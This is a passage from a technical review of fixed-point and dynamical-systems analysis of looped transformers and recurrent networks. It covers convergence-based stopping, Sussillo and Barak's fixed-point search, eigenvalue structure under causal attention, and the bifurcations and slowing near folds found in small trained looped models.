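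Outputs that decoded to a correct grid typically had a weight of about 1,400, compared with 0.56 for grids with 33 wrong cells. If one of these wrong grids follows a correct one, γ is below 0.001, so the solution barely changes. Over the same 36 updates, InfiLoop kept its solution to every puzzle it had solved. Li and colleagues call this self-verification, but the weights could reflect confidence rather than correctness. The best test would be a wrong grid that the model predicts with high confidence.

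The step sizes also suggest that most of InfiLoop's failed runs were probably still moving, rather than resting at a wrong fixed point. For any bounded sequence of weights, the long-run average of γ is at most 1 − β, and equals it only if the weights stop varying. On unsolved puzzles γ stayed well below 0.56, so the weights must have kept changing.

Li and colleagues report that InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 layers, but the late gains are small. Accuracy was 90.9% at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960. The 97.9% in their main comparison comes from a separate evaluation of the complete system. In the long test, a retrained TRM still solved 83.65% at 24,960 layers, so not every TRM shows the decline after 468 layers.

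Overthinking also occurs in language models. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model with standard fine-tuning lost 77.2% of its score on grade-school math problems when it ran beyond its training depth. Limiting the size of updates and correcting their direction reduced the drop to 0.8%. This remedy also gives the block a signal that identifies the current loop, so the loops no longer repeat a single map with a fixed point, as in the Universal Transformer.

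Step size can be adjusted after training. *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a program that takes larger steps while the state makes steady progress and smaller ones when it fluctuates, which improved accuracy on several reasoning tasks. But changing the step size doesn't move a block's fixed points, because if F(h, e) = h, then h + γ·(F(h, e) − h) is also h. Smaller steps can help a state reach or keep a solution, but they can't correct a wrong fixed point.

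### Stopping when the state settles

If a settled state needs no more loops, the model can stop when it converges. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built FPRM, a 7-million-parameter model that does this. It stops when another full loop would change every coordinate by less than 10% of the largest coordinate. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) groups FPRM with Equilibrium Reasoners and Attractor Models as designs organized around equilibria.

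A state that circles a fixed point would never pass this test, so FPRM takes smaller steps when progress stalls. In the worked example h' = −h + 3, a half step lands on the fixed point at 1.5 immediately. This kind of damping works near a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a real part below 1. Damping can't help with h' = 2·h + 3, where even a small step leads away from −3. Because FPRM tests the change that a full step would make, it can't pass by taking tiny steps, although it also stops if its step size becomes too small.

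Stopping this way uses less computation on some tasks and more on others. In one test, the model applies a sequence of rearrangements to five objects and reports the final order. After training on up to 32 rearrangements, FPRM solved 98.1% of problems with 128, using about 120 iterations on average. A TRM with an added convolution layer solved 91.4% with a fixed 320 iterations, but only 65.3% when it used its learned halting unit. On Sudoku-Extreme, FPRM typically took 400 to 700 iterations, compared with TRM's 336. Over three training runs, FPRM averaged 80.6% accuracy and TRM averaged 66.9%. FPRM's best reported score was 94.2%, with settings that allow more iterations. On the hardest puzzles, it still hadn't met the stopping criterion after 10,000 layers.

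Language models can apply such a rule to each token. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a 57-million-parameter model with an average of eight loops. The median token's output had settled by loop six, but about 10% of tokens were still changing at loop eight. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest.

Logan then compared two stopping rules on the finished model and found that measuring convergence directly worked better than predicting it. The first rule freezes a token once its output probabilities barely change between loops, and it matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94. The second uses a small linear classifier, trained to predict from the current state whether the model's top choice will still change, and it needed 7.99 loops.

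The comparison is weaker evidence about learned halting in general, because it covers one simple classifier and one training run. On a Sudoku test, Huang, Geng and Kolter's learned halting unit cut the average number of iterations from 1,024 to 58.7, while accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. Their unit learns to predict whether the answer is correct. Logan's rule tests only whether the answer has stopped changing, so a token with a stable but wrong prediction passes.

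Using fewer loops on average also doesn't guarantee faster generation. Logan's program still ran every loop for every token and discarded the unneeded results. Timing five loops against eight suggests that a perfect implementation would be about 1.5 times as fast.

### The cost of convergence

Convergence helps on harder inputs because nobody knows in advance how many loops a problem needs. If a model keeps its answer once it has found it, a user can set a high loop limit without losing correct answers on easy problems. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks and the Equilibrium Reasoners both solved more hard problems when they ran far beyond their training depth.

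The case against convergence is strongest for contractions. A strong contraction shrinks any difference between two states to almost nothing within a few loops, however hard the input is. The model soon loses any intermediate result it can't recompute from the input, such as a list of options a search has already ruled out. Movahedi and colleagues warn that too much contraction severely limits what a model can express, so they let training adjust its strength instead of enforcing it. Anil and colleagues also chose designs that don't guarantee contraction, because it was unclear whether a guarantee would make models less expressive.

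But a loop can settle reliably without being a contraction. In the prefix-sum task, for example, the model must determine at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. Suppose that in every loop each position copies its left neighbour's value and flips it if its own bit is 1, and that the first position copies a 0. For the bits 1011 and a starting state of 0000, the state becomes 1011, 1110, 1100 and then 1101, which is the correct answer, and it stays there.

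Any other starting state gives the same result within four loops, because the first position is right after one loop, the second after two, and so on. A wrong value moves one position to the right in each loop, without shrinking, until it leaves the string, so a string of 512 bits can take 512 loops. Long computations are therefore compatible with path independence, but not with a loop that strongly shrinks every difference at every step.

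A drawback of path independence is that restarting the model from a different state can't change its answer. Restarts raised the Equilibrium Reasoner's Sudoku accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8% only because some starts led to different answers within 64 iterations. If a fully path-independent model settles on a wrong answer, correcting it requires changing the input or the weights, as Ren and Liu did by relabelling digits and using different checkpoints.

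## Fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks and how it carries over to loops

Running a loop shows where the state goes from a given start, but it misses fixed points the state never reaches, such as a saddle on the border between the basins of a right and a wrong answer. Neuroscientists have a method for finding such points in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their state with the same weights at every step. With state h and current input x, the update is h' = F(h, x), the same form as a loop map.

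### Searching for states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the method to explain how trained networks perform simple tasks. Their networks run in continuous time. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the method works like this:

1. Hold the input x constant, often at zero.
2. Define q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², half the squared distance that one update moves the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
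3. Choose many starting states from the network's normal activity. From each one, let an optimizer adjust h to reduce q, without changing the weights.
4. Keep the states where q is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
5. Compute the Jacobian J at each point. Its eigenvalues show whether the state is attracted, repelled or rotated, and its eigenvectors show in which directions.
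6. Start the network just beside each unstable point, see where it goes, and combine the results into a map of the computation.

Minimizing q finds saddles that running the network misses. Near a fixed point, each update multiplies a displacement δ by J, so any part of δ along an unstable direction grows. In the same region, q is approximately ½‖(J − I)δ‖², which has its only minimum at δ = 0 even when some directions are unstable, as long as no eigenvalue of J equals 1.

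In the earlier example with a saddle at (6, −3), a loop that starts at (0, −2.9) approaches the saddle for three steps and then leaves. Here q = ½(3 − 0.5·h₁)² + ½(h₂ + 3)². Gradient descent on q with a step size of 1 moves the same starting state to (1.5, −3), (2.63, −3) and (3.47, −3), and converges to the saddle. Running the network backwards wouldn't help, because that only swaps the attracting and repelling directions, and a saddle has both.

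Root-finders such as Broyden's method can also reach unstable points. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad look for one solution per input, while Sussillo and Barak look for as many points as possible. Minimizing q is also useful when no fixed point exists. For example, the map h' = h + h² + 0.01 moves every state upward, but q has a minimum at 0, where the step is only 0.01. A state starting at −0.5 takes 27 steps to pass 0.5 and spends more than half of them within 0.1 of zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost of a fixed point.

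Around a slow point, the Jacobian describes the dynamics well only at intermediate distances. The displacement must be large enough for the Jacobian's effect to exceed the small step the map still takes at the slow point, and small enough for the map's curvature to be negligible.

The search isn't guaranteed to find every fixed point. Because it starts from states in the network's normal activity, it tends to find fixed points near those states. Golub and Sussillo released a software toolbox for the search, FixedPointFinder, in 2018, and researchers still use the method. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, describes running the search from six starting states for each of two rhythms, keeping points where q is below 10⁻¹⁰, and then grouping duplicates.

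### A three-bit memory

In Sussillo and Barak's best-known example, a network of 1,000 units has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse from its matching input and ignore pulses from the other two. The network has to remember one of eight combinations of signs, which correspond to the corners of a cube.

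They started the search from 600 states recorded while the network switched between memories, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. A state placed just beside one of these saddles moved to one of two memories, depending on the side. There were more saddles than the 12 edges of a cube because some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious role.

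A one-bit memory shows what a saddle does. Suppose each update doubles the state and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. The stable points are −1 and 1, and 0 is an unstable point. If a pulse adds 0.8 to a state at −1, the state becomes −0.2 and later updates return it to −1. If the pulse adds 1.2 instead, the state becomes 0.2 and later updates take it to 1. The unstable point therefore determines how strong a pulse must be to change the memory.

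In a 1,000-dimensional space, a saddle and its 999 attracting directions form the border between two basins. Sussillo and Barak checked this by repeating one switch with pulses of increasing strength. The state passed closer and closer to the saddle, until a pulse was strong enough to push it across to the new memory.

### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

Some tasks need a memory that varies continuously. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. With the input held at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, spread along a curve, an arrangement called a line attractor. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end of the curve, and negative words such as "horrible"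 push it towards the other. Neutral words barely move it, so its position along the curve represents a running total of the evidence.

The eigenvalues determine how long the total persists. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size after 1/|ln|λ|| words, which is about 1,000 words for λ = 0.999 and 100 for λ = 0.99. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, this decay took around 1,000 words along the slowest direction and around 100 along the next two. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from beginning to end.

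To see which words the network remembers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used two kinds of eigenvector. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which J stretches or shrinks without turning, and here it points along the line. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of a push ends up in that direction. If a word pushes the state by b, its effect k words later, along this direction, is

λᵏ · r · (ℓᵀb)

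For example, suppose each update maps a displacement (a, b) to (a + 0.5b, 0.5b). The line runs along r = (1, 0), and the left eigenvector is ℓ = (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to the line, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and converges to (1, 0). The final distance along the line is 1, which equals the dot product of ℓ and the initial push.

Even on this simple task, the linear approximation had an error of about 10% over a single step. Errors accumulated over many steps, and a network that used only the approximation classified reviews much less accurately. Adding up evidence along a line also can't explain phrases such as "not bad". A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The network again had a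 line of slow points, and faster-decaying directions accounted for how long the effects of these modifiers lasted.

According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that choose among N categories typically have an attractor with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories.

### The input stays constant, but each prompt has its own map

Holding the input constant, the first step of the method, is somewhat artificial for a recurrent network, which normally receives a new input at every step. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks that receive random noise and produce random sequences. The state always went to a single fixed point without noise, but with noise it circled through several regions, and the fixed point did not explain this motion.

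A looped transformer with input injection avoids this problem because the encoded input e stays constant, so the map a researcher analyses is the one the model runs. The closest example in Sussillo and Barak's work is a network that produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. For each of 51 inputs, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the circling trajectory, with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues at this point closely predicted the wave's frequency, although the state never came near the point. Huginn's orbits could surround similar points, and minimizing q from states on an orbit would be a way to find them.

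A constant input also changes how to interpret the eigenvectors. A word in a review pushes the state once, but input injection repeats the push in every loop. After T loops, the total effect along a direction with eigenvalue λ is (1 − λᵀ) / (1 − λ) times the effect of a single push. With λ = 0.9, that is 3.4 times after four loops and 10 times in the limit. Directions with eigenvalues near 1 should therefore respond most strongly to changes in the prompt, if the injected input pushes the state along them.

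The drawback is that every prompt has its own map and its own fixed points. In the three-bit task, one set of 26 points covers every sequence of pulses, because the pulses move the state without changing the points. In a looped transformer, changing the prompt can move the fixed points, create them or remove them. In the example h' = 0.5·h + e, the fixed point is at 2e, so it moves with e. In the earlier map h' = 2·h + e, capped to the range from −9 to 9, the unstable point is at −3 when e = 3. As e increases to 9, it moves down to −9 and meets the stable point there. When e is above 9, both are gone and every state goes to 9.

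*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) proves that changing the input can make fixed points disappear in small trained models that solve 4 × 4 Sudokus. In 51 computer-checked cases, gradually changing the input made a stable but wrong fixed point collide with an unstable one, and both disappeared. Fixed points found for one prompt may therefore be of little use for another.

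A researcher can still compare prompts by repeating the analysis for each one. Neuroscientists do this on a smaller scale. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares separate sets of fixed points for four phases of a memory task. Ouro is an exception among the large looped models because it has no input injection. All prompts of the same length share one map, so a single analysis could in principle cover them. But Ouro runs for only a few loops and its state keeps drifting, so the state may never get near the fixed points a search would find.

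### Half a million coordinates

Sussillo and Barak's largest network had 1,000 coordinates. Huginn's state has 5,280 for every token, so the state for a 100-token prompt has 528,000. That is still small enough to store easily, and computing the gradient of q takes only one forward and one backward pass through the core. Minimizing q from a few starting states should therefore be practical.

Getting the search to converge is harder. For h' = 0.99·h + 3, each loop removes 1% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, but a gradient step of size 1 on q removes only 0.01%. The gradient of q contains J − I twice, so directions that converge slowly in the loop converge much more slowly in the search. Sussillo and Barak used a second-order optimizer, which estimates the curvature of q and takes longer steps where q is flat. It would reach the fixed point of this map in one step. A version for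 Huginn would have to estimate the curvature without storing the full curvature matrix.

Low numerical precision is another obstacle. Large models often use 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide the difference between a fixed point and a slow point. Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, converted Huginn's weights and states to 32-bit numbers before computing eigenvalues.

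Even a perfect optimizer could miss important points in such a large space. The method worked well on sentiment classifiers partly because two or three directions captured about 90% of the variation in their states, so a few hundred starting points covered the relevant region. It is unclear whether Huginn's states are similarly confined for a given prompt.

### What causal attention contributes

In language models, attention is causal, meaning that no token receives information from later ones. This makes the problem much easier. Write the state as h = (h₁, …, hₙ), with one vector per token, and let Fᵢ be the part of the loop map that produces token i's new vector. Fᵢ depends only on h₁ to hᵢ, so its derivative with respect to any later token is zero. For three tokens, the Jacobian is

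J = [ J₁₁ 0 0 ; J₂₁ J₂₂ 0 ; J₃₁ J₃₂ J₃₃ ]

where each Jᵢⱼ is a block that shows how token i's new vector responds to token j's old one. This structure survives any number of layers, because the product of two matrices of this form has the same form.

The eigenvalues of J are the numbers λ for which det(J − λI) = 0. The determinant of a block-triangular matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks:

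det(J − λI) = det(J₁₁ − λI) · det(J₂₂ − λI) · det(J₃₃ − λI)

The product is zero exactly when one of its factors is zero, so the eigenvalues of the whole loop are those of the individual tokens' blocks, taken together. Buehlmaier proves this for causal looped transformers and confirms it numerically in a small model, where the two sets of eigenvalues differed by at most 4 × 10⁻⁸.

For 100 tokens in Huginn, the full Jacobian has about 279 billion entries and would take 1.1 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. The 100 diagonal blocks together take 11 gigabytes, and each is small enough for an ordinary eigenvalue program. A prompt's fixed point is stable if every token's block has a spectral radius below 1, and unstable if any block's radius is above 1. This block-by-block test doesn't apply to models without a causal mask, such as the Sudoku solvers of Tomihari and Karakida.

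Earlier tokens still affect a later token's eigenvalues, but only through their states, because the later token's block is evaluated at the states it attends to. The earlier tokens' own blocks don't enter the calculation.

Causal attention also lets a researcher search for fixed points one token at a time. The first token's fixed points don't depend on the rest of the prompt. With the first token held at one of them, the second token has its own map with 5,280 coordinates, and the same procedure applies to each later token. Two prompts that begin with the same 50 tokens share the dynamics of those tokens, so a researcher can reuse the analysis of a common system prompt. However, the number of combinations can grow quickly. If each token had three fixed points whatever the earlier tokens did, 100 tokens would have 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Listing them all would be impossible,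 so the search would have to concentrate on states near the ones the model visits.

The blocks below the diagonal don't affect the eigenvalues, but they can cause large temporary growth. Suppose each of ten tokens holds one number, and each loop sets a token to twice its left neighbour's old value, with the first token fixed by the input. All diagonal blocks are zero, so the spectral radius is zero. Yet a disturbance of 1 in the first token becomes 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 512 in the tenth, nine loops later, before disappearing on the next loop. The Jacobian is non-normal, and a researcher who looked only at its eigenvalues would miss this growth.

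In Buehlmaier's small untrained models, the blocks between tokens were fairly weak, and most of the non-normality was within each token's own block. Trained language models may differ, because training can strengthen the connections between tokens.

### Eigenvalues without the matrix

A program can find the largest eigenvalues of J without storing J, using only the product Jv for a given vector v. This product is the rate at which the loop's output changes when the state moves in the direction v. Software for training neural networks can compute it exactly, with about as much compute as a few passes through the core. Comparing the outputs for h + εv and h − εv, with a small ε, gives a good approximation.

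The simplest method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by J and rescales it each time. The component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates, and its growth per step gives the spectral radius. This is slow if the two largest eigenvalues are close. If they are 0.99 and 0.98, the second component still has 36% of its original size relative to the first after 100 products. Arnoldi's method is usually faster because it also keeps the earlier vectors. It projects J onto the space they span, giving a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest ones of J.

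*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a single step of power iteration during training to penalize a large spectral radius. Finding the fixed point at every training step would take too much computation, so the penalty applies at the current state. One step gives a rough estimate, especially if J is non-normal. In the earlier example, both eigenvalues are 0.9, but multiplying the vector (0, 1) by J once makes it about five times as long. Reusing the vector from the previous training step improves the estimate.

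Some eigenvalues come from the architecture rather than from what the model has learned. Because LayerNorm removes the mean, adding the same number to all of a token's coordinates doesn't change what the layers compute. In Buehlmaier's loops with a single carry ρ, such a shift shrinks by a factor of exactly ρ per loop, so every token has an eigenvalue of ρ. An analysis of the computation should exclude these eigenvalues.

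### How far the method has got on large models

For large looped language models, researchers have published only parts of the analysis:

| Step | Small recurrent networks | Large looped language models |
|---|---|---|
| Find the resting states the model reaches | yes | approximately, by running up to 128 loops |
| Search for saddles and slow points with q | yes | no published search |
| Compute the largest eigenvalues | yes | for Huginn, after 32 loops |
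| Interpret the eigenvectors | yes | no published analysis |
| Combine the points into a map of the computation | yes | no published map |

Li computed eigenvalues for Huginn on 30 prompts using Arnoldi's method. The spectral radius averaged 1.064 and was above 1 for nine of the prompts. Since it was at most 1 for the other 21, those nine must have averaged at least 1.21. A disturbance that kept growing at this rate would double in less than four loops. Disturbances in Huginn shrank in the noise test of Dau and colleagues, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Li's result. That test mostly averages over directions, while the spectral radius depends on the single worst direction of the worst token.

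Li measured the Jacobian at the state Huginn had reached after 32 loops, without checking that the state had stopped changing, so the result doesn't show that Huginn has unstable fixed points there. Labovich points out that a loop practically never reaches an unstable fixed point, so at least some of the nine states were probably still changing. They may have been passing through a region of temporary growth on the way to a stable fixed point, or moving around an unstable one in orbits small enough for the loose threshold of Blayney and colleagues to count them as fixed points. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could minimize q from the same 30 states and measure the eigenvalues again at the resulting points.

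Li studied why Huginn fails when its weights are rounded to 4-bit numbers to save memory. Coarsely rounding only the matrix that mixes the state with the input raised the average spectral radius to 1.145, with values above 1 for all 30 prompts. The rounded model's top predictions matched the original's for only 10.5% of tokens. After the same rounding, the retrofitted Llama's state moved away from the original model's state, but the distance between them stayed almost constant after four loops. Li interprets this as a fixed point that has moved. The model still scored zero on math problems when all its looped weights were rounded this way, so a loop can stay stable and still give wrong answers.

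The later steps of the method need more computation and a more interpretable output. A sentiment classifier has a single set of output weights, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues could check directly that the line of fixed points aligned with those weights. Huginn's state passes through two more layers before it becomes a prediction, so the meaning of a direction in that state depends on how those layers process it. So far, the full analysis is practical mainly in very small models. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, located stable points and saddles in looped transformers with 16 coordinates and a single input token, and followed them as the input changed.

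## A full dynamical analysis of small looped transformers

Kim's looped transformers are small enough for most of the analysis that Sussillo and Barak developed for recurrent networks. Each has a state of 16 numbers and a single input token carrying evidence, and has to decide whether that evidence is positive or negative. Kim sometimes withdraws the evidence, which favours networks that can hold a decision in the state.

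All fifteen networks that Kim trained reached an accuracy of 1.000, but networks with the same architecture and training objective worked in different ways, depending strongly on their random starting weights. These differences are not visible in the accuracy, but they affect how many loops a hard decision takes.

### Bifurcations

A small change in the input usually moves a fixed point only slightly. At some inputs, however, fixed points appear, disappear or change stability, which is called a bifurcation. To find one, a researcher changes the input in small steps, solves for the fixed point at each step starting from the previous solution, and tracks the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. A stable fixed point can disappear or lose stability only when an eigenvalue reaches an absolute value of 1.

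A loop with a single number as its state can already make a decision:

h' = tanh(2·h + e)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without evidence (e = 0), the loop has an unstable point at 0 and stable points at −0.96 and 0.96, which can stand for the answers "negative" and "positive". Because these two points are stable, the loop keeps its answer after the evidence is removed.

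Positive evidence moves the "negative" stable point up from −0.96 and the unstable point down. At e = 0.5 they are at −0.80 and −0.59, and at e ≈ 0.533 they meet at −0.71 and vanish. With any stronger evidence, every state goes to the "positive" answer. This merger is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, and in a network with 16 coordinates the unstable point is a saddle. The derivative at the "negative" stable point rises from 0.17 without evidence to 0.71 at e = 0.5 and 1 at the fold.

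An eigenvalue can also reach −1, after which the state typically alternates between two values, or a complex pair of eigenvalues can exceed 1 in absolute value. *Infinitely Many Attracting Periodic Circles in Higher Dimensions* (2026) lists the conditions for all three bifurcations in the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example.

A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation occurs when a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the unit circle. The fixed point still exists but stops attracting nearby states, which may then circulate around it. Suppose each loop rotates the displacement from a fixed point by 60 degrees and changes its length from r to r·(1 + μ − r²). With μ = −0.04, small displacements shrink to zero. With μ = 0.04, they grow toward r = 0.2, where 1 + μ − r² equals 1, and the state keeps circling at that distance.

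If the state turns 60 degrees on each loop, it repeats every six loops. If the turn were an irrational fraction of a full circle, the state would never repeat and would come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle. *Dynamical analysis of r-Chialvo neuron map with cosine memristive* (2026) notes that the circle created by this bifurcation can contain either kind of motion. Huginn's rare orbits could also come from this bifurcation.

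### Ten initializations

Across ten initializations, Kim found five networks with folds and one with a Neimark–Sacker transition. One network was rigid, showing neither transition. The other three had a single stable state.

A network with one stable state can still output the sign of the evidence, because the location of that state can depend on the input. But if every state returns to the same point once the evidence is gone, the network can retain its decision only during the return. It can be perfectly accurate if its output is read before that information fades.

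These counts show that several mechanisms can arise, but they are too small to estimate how common each one is. Finding a mechanism in one of ten networks is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

### Slowing near a fold

Just past a fold, the stable point is gone, but a slow point remains in its place. A decision therefore takes longest when the evidence is barely strong enough to force it. Kim derives how long from a one-dimensional approximation of the trained network:

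u' = u + g·ε + b·u²

Here u is the state's displacement from the meeting point along the direction whose eigenvalue reaches 1, and ε is how far the evidence lies beyond the fold. The constant g measures how strongly the evidence moves the state in this direction, and b measures the curvature of the map. Both come from derivatives of the trained map at the fold. In the tanh example, g is 0.5 and b is about 1.41. The other 15 directions can be ignored because their eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, so displacements along them shrink much faster.

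Take g and b to be positive. Before the fold, at −ε, the fixed points solve b·u² = g·ε, so they lie at u = ±√(g·ε/b). The derivative of the map is 1 + 2·b·u, which at the lower, stable point equals 1 − 2·√(b·g·ε). The spectral gap is the difference between this eigenvalue and 1:

gap = 2·√(b·g·ε)

Beyond the fold, at +ε, there is no fixed point. Each loop moves the state by g·ε + b·u², and near the fold these steps are so small that an integral can replace the sum. Starting from u = 0, the number of loops needed to escape is

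τ = ∫ du / (g·ε + b·u²) = π / (2·√(b·g·ε))

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Multiplying the two results cancels g, b and ε:

τ · gap = π

The product is π only if the state starts at the meeting point. A state that started far below it would need twice as many loops, so the product would be 2π.

The approximation improves as ε shrinks. The table uses g = b = 1 and counts the loops until u exceeds 1.

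| ε | Loops from u = 0 | Gap at −ε | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 | 0.2 | 3.40 |
| 0.0001 | 161 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| 0.000001 | 1,577 | 0.002 | 3.15 |

In the trained networks with folds, Kim measured a product of 3.146 ± 0.017, in agreement with π. This is strong evidence that the transition is a fold controlled by one direction. It is not much evidence about transformers in particular, because any smooth map with an ordinary fold gives the same number. Predicting the loop count and the gap separately is a harder test, since each depends on g and b. Kim did this too, using only local derivatives of the trained map.

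Slow decisions also cause problems for stopping rules based on how far the state moves. With ε = 0.0001, the first step from u = 0 is only 0.0001 long, so a program could easily treat the state as settled about 160 loops before the answer would change. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's long stays near wrong Sudoku answers could be passages of this kind, or slow escapes from a saddle.

### The problems that remain unsolved

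The slowing law also predicts how many problems remain undecided after N loops. Because τ is proportional to 1/√ε, a problem takes more than N loops only if ε is smaller than some constant divided by N². If difficulties are spread smoothly across the fold, the share of problems in this narrow range is proportional to its width:

P(τ > N) ∝ N⁻²

Suppose g = b = 1 and ε is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then about 0.24% of problems are still undecided after 32 loops, and 0.06% after 64. Doubling the number of loops cuts the undecided share by three quarters, so a hundredfold reduction takes ten times as many loops.

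The exponent depends on the mix of problems. If a dataset contains no problems close to the fold, decision times have a maximum and the tail ends there. If problems cluster at the fold, the tail can be heavier than N⁻².

This tail is compatible with the exponential fall in average loss that Prairie and colleagues found in Parcae. If that curve reflects the approach to a fixed point on typical inputs, as Buehlmaier suggests, a tail of rare inputs near a fold could easily go unnoticed in the average.

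The fold's scaling law disappears in Kim's network with the Neimark–Sacker transition, because the fixed point persists but becomes unstable, leaving no slow passage. A state near the unstable fixed point spirals outward, and in the example above its displacement grows by a factor of about 1 + μ per loop. The time to reach a given distance is roughly proportional to 1/μ, but it also depends on how close to the fixed point the state began, so multiplying it by the gap, which is roughly μ, gives no universal constant. The state also keeps circulating, so there is no settling time to measure.

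### Whether the task determines the mechanism

Analysing one network would be enough if every network trained on a task ended up with the same fixed points. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, regularization and random seed. The tasks were the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

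For the three-bit memory, they turned each network into a graph whose nodes were its fixed points. To draw the links, they started the network 100 times just beside each point and recorded where the state went. The graphs were very similar across architectures, even though the shapes of the networks' trajectories differed. However, the method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded those with an unusual number, which were less than 10% of the population. Most networks therefore shared a structure, but the comparison left out the clearest exceptions.

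Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety on other tasks. In the simplest task, a network of two neurons starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 networks from random weights. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some circled on a closed path that passed near it, and some passed through it once before decaying to zero. All three kinds solve the task, and they differ mainly in what happens after time 10.

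They also trained 400 networks on each of three larger tasks. In the first, which was to compare two pulses separated by a delay, some networks stored the first pulse in slow points and others in cycles. In the second, which was to reproduce a time interval, 93% of the networks used one of four types of solution. But in the third, which was to add up one of two inputs and had also been used in the 2019 study, the networks differed only in degree.

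Turner and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the 2019 tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end, leaving the state unconstrained until then. If they are right, training a looped transformer with random loop counts, as was done for Huginn, should allow less variation in mechanism than training it with a fixed number of loops.

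Small changes to a task can also change the mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to hold back a response for a set time. Some networks waited by moving past slow points, and others by travelling around a cycle. Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response, during which the output had to return to zero, made cycles far more common. One network switched from a line of slow points to a cycle during training.

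Kurtkaya and colleagues trace part of this to the learning rate, using the same fold equation as Kim, in continuous time. Longer waits require a smaller ε, which makes the waiting time very sensitive to small errors in the weights. The highest learning rate at which training works scales as the delay to the power of −4 to −5, so doubling the delay lowers this limit by a factor of 16 to 32. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to form cycles.

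Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, classified 1,524 networks by how they held memories. The networks were all trained on one memory task, with varied training settings and starting weights. In 703 networks, each memory was a stable fixed point. Another 534 held the memory only while their state drifted slowly towards a fixed point that did not store it. A further 182 used cycles, and 105 used a mixture of mechanisms. The drifting networks forgot when the delay was more than twice as long as in training, but they tolerated noise better than those with stable memories. Kim's networks with a single stable state may work like the drifting networks.

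### Why training often finds fixed points

A task may not require a mechanism even when almost all networks trained on it share that mechanism. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two inputs, using ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 learned the familiar solution, with one line of slow points for each input. They then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones, and it solved the task with oscillations instead of storing the total in slow points. The same method produced three-bit memories without stable fixed points.

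These alternatives can lie close to the standard solution. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from 64-unit networks trained to store three bits and changed the weights in small steps along directions that hardly affect the output. After each step, they corrected any change in the output with a little ordinary training. The eight stable points eventually disappeared, but the networks still solved the task with an accuracy above 0.999. The state now kept moving within one of eight separate regions, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. A search for fixed points in such a network would not reveal how it stores its memories.

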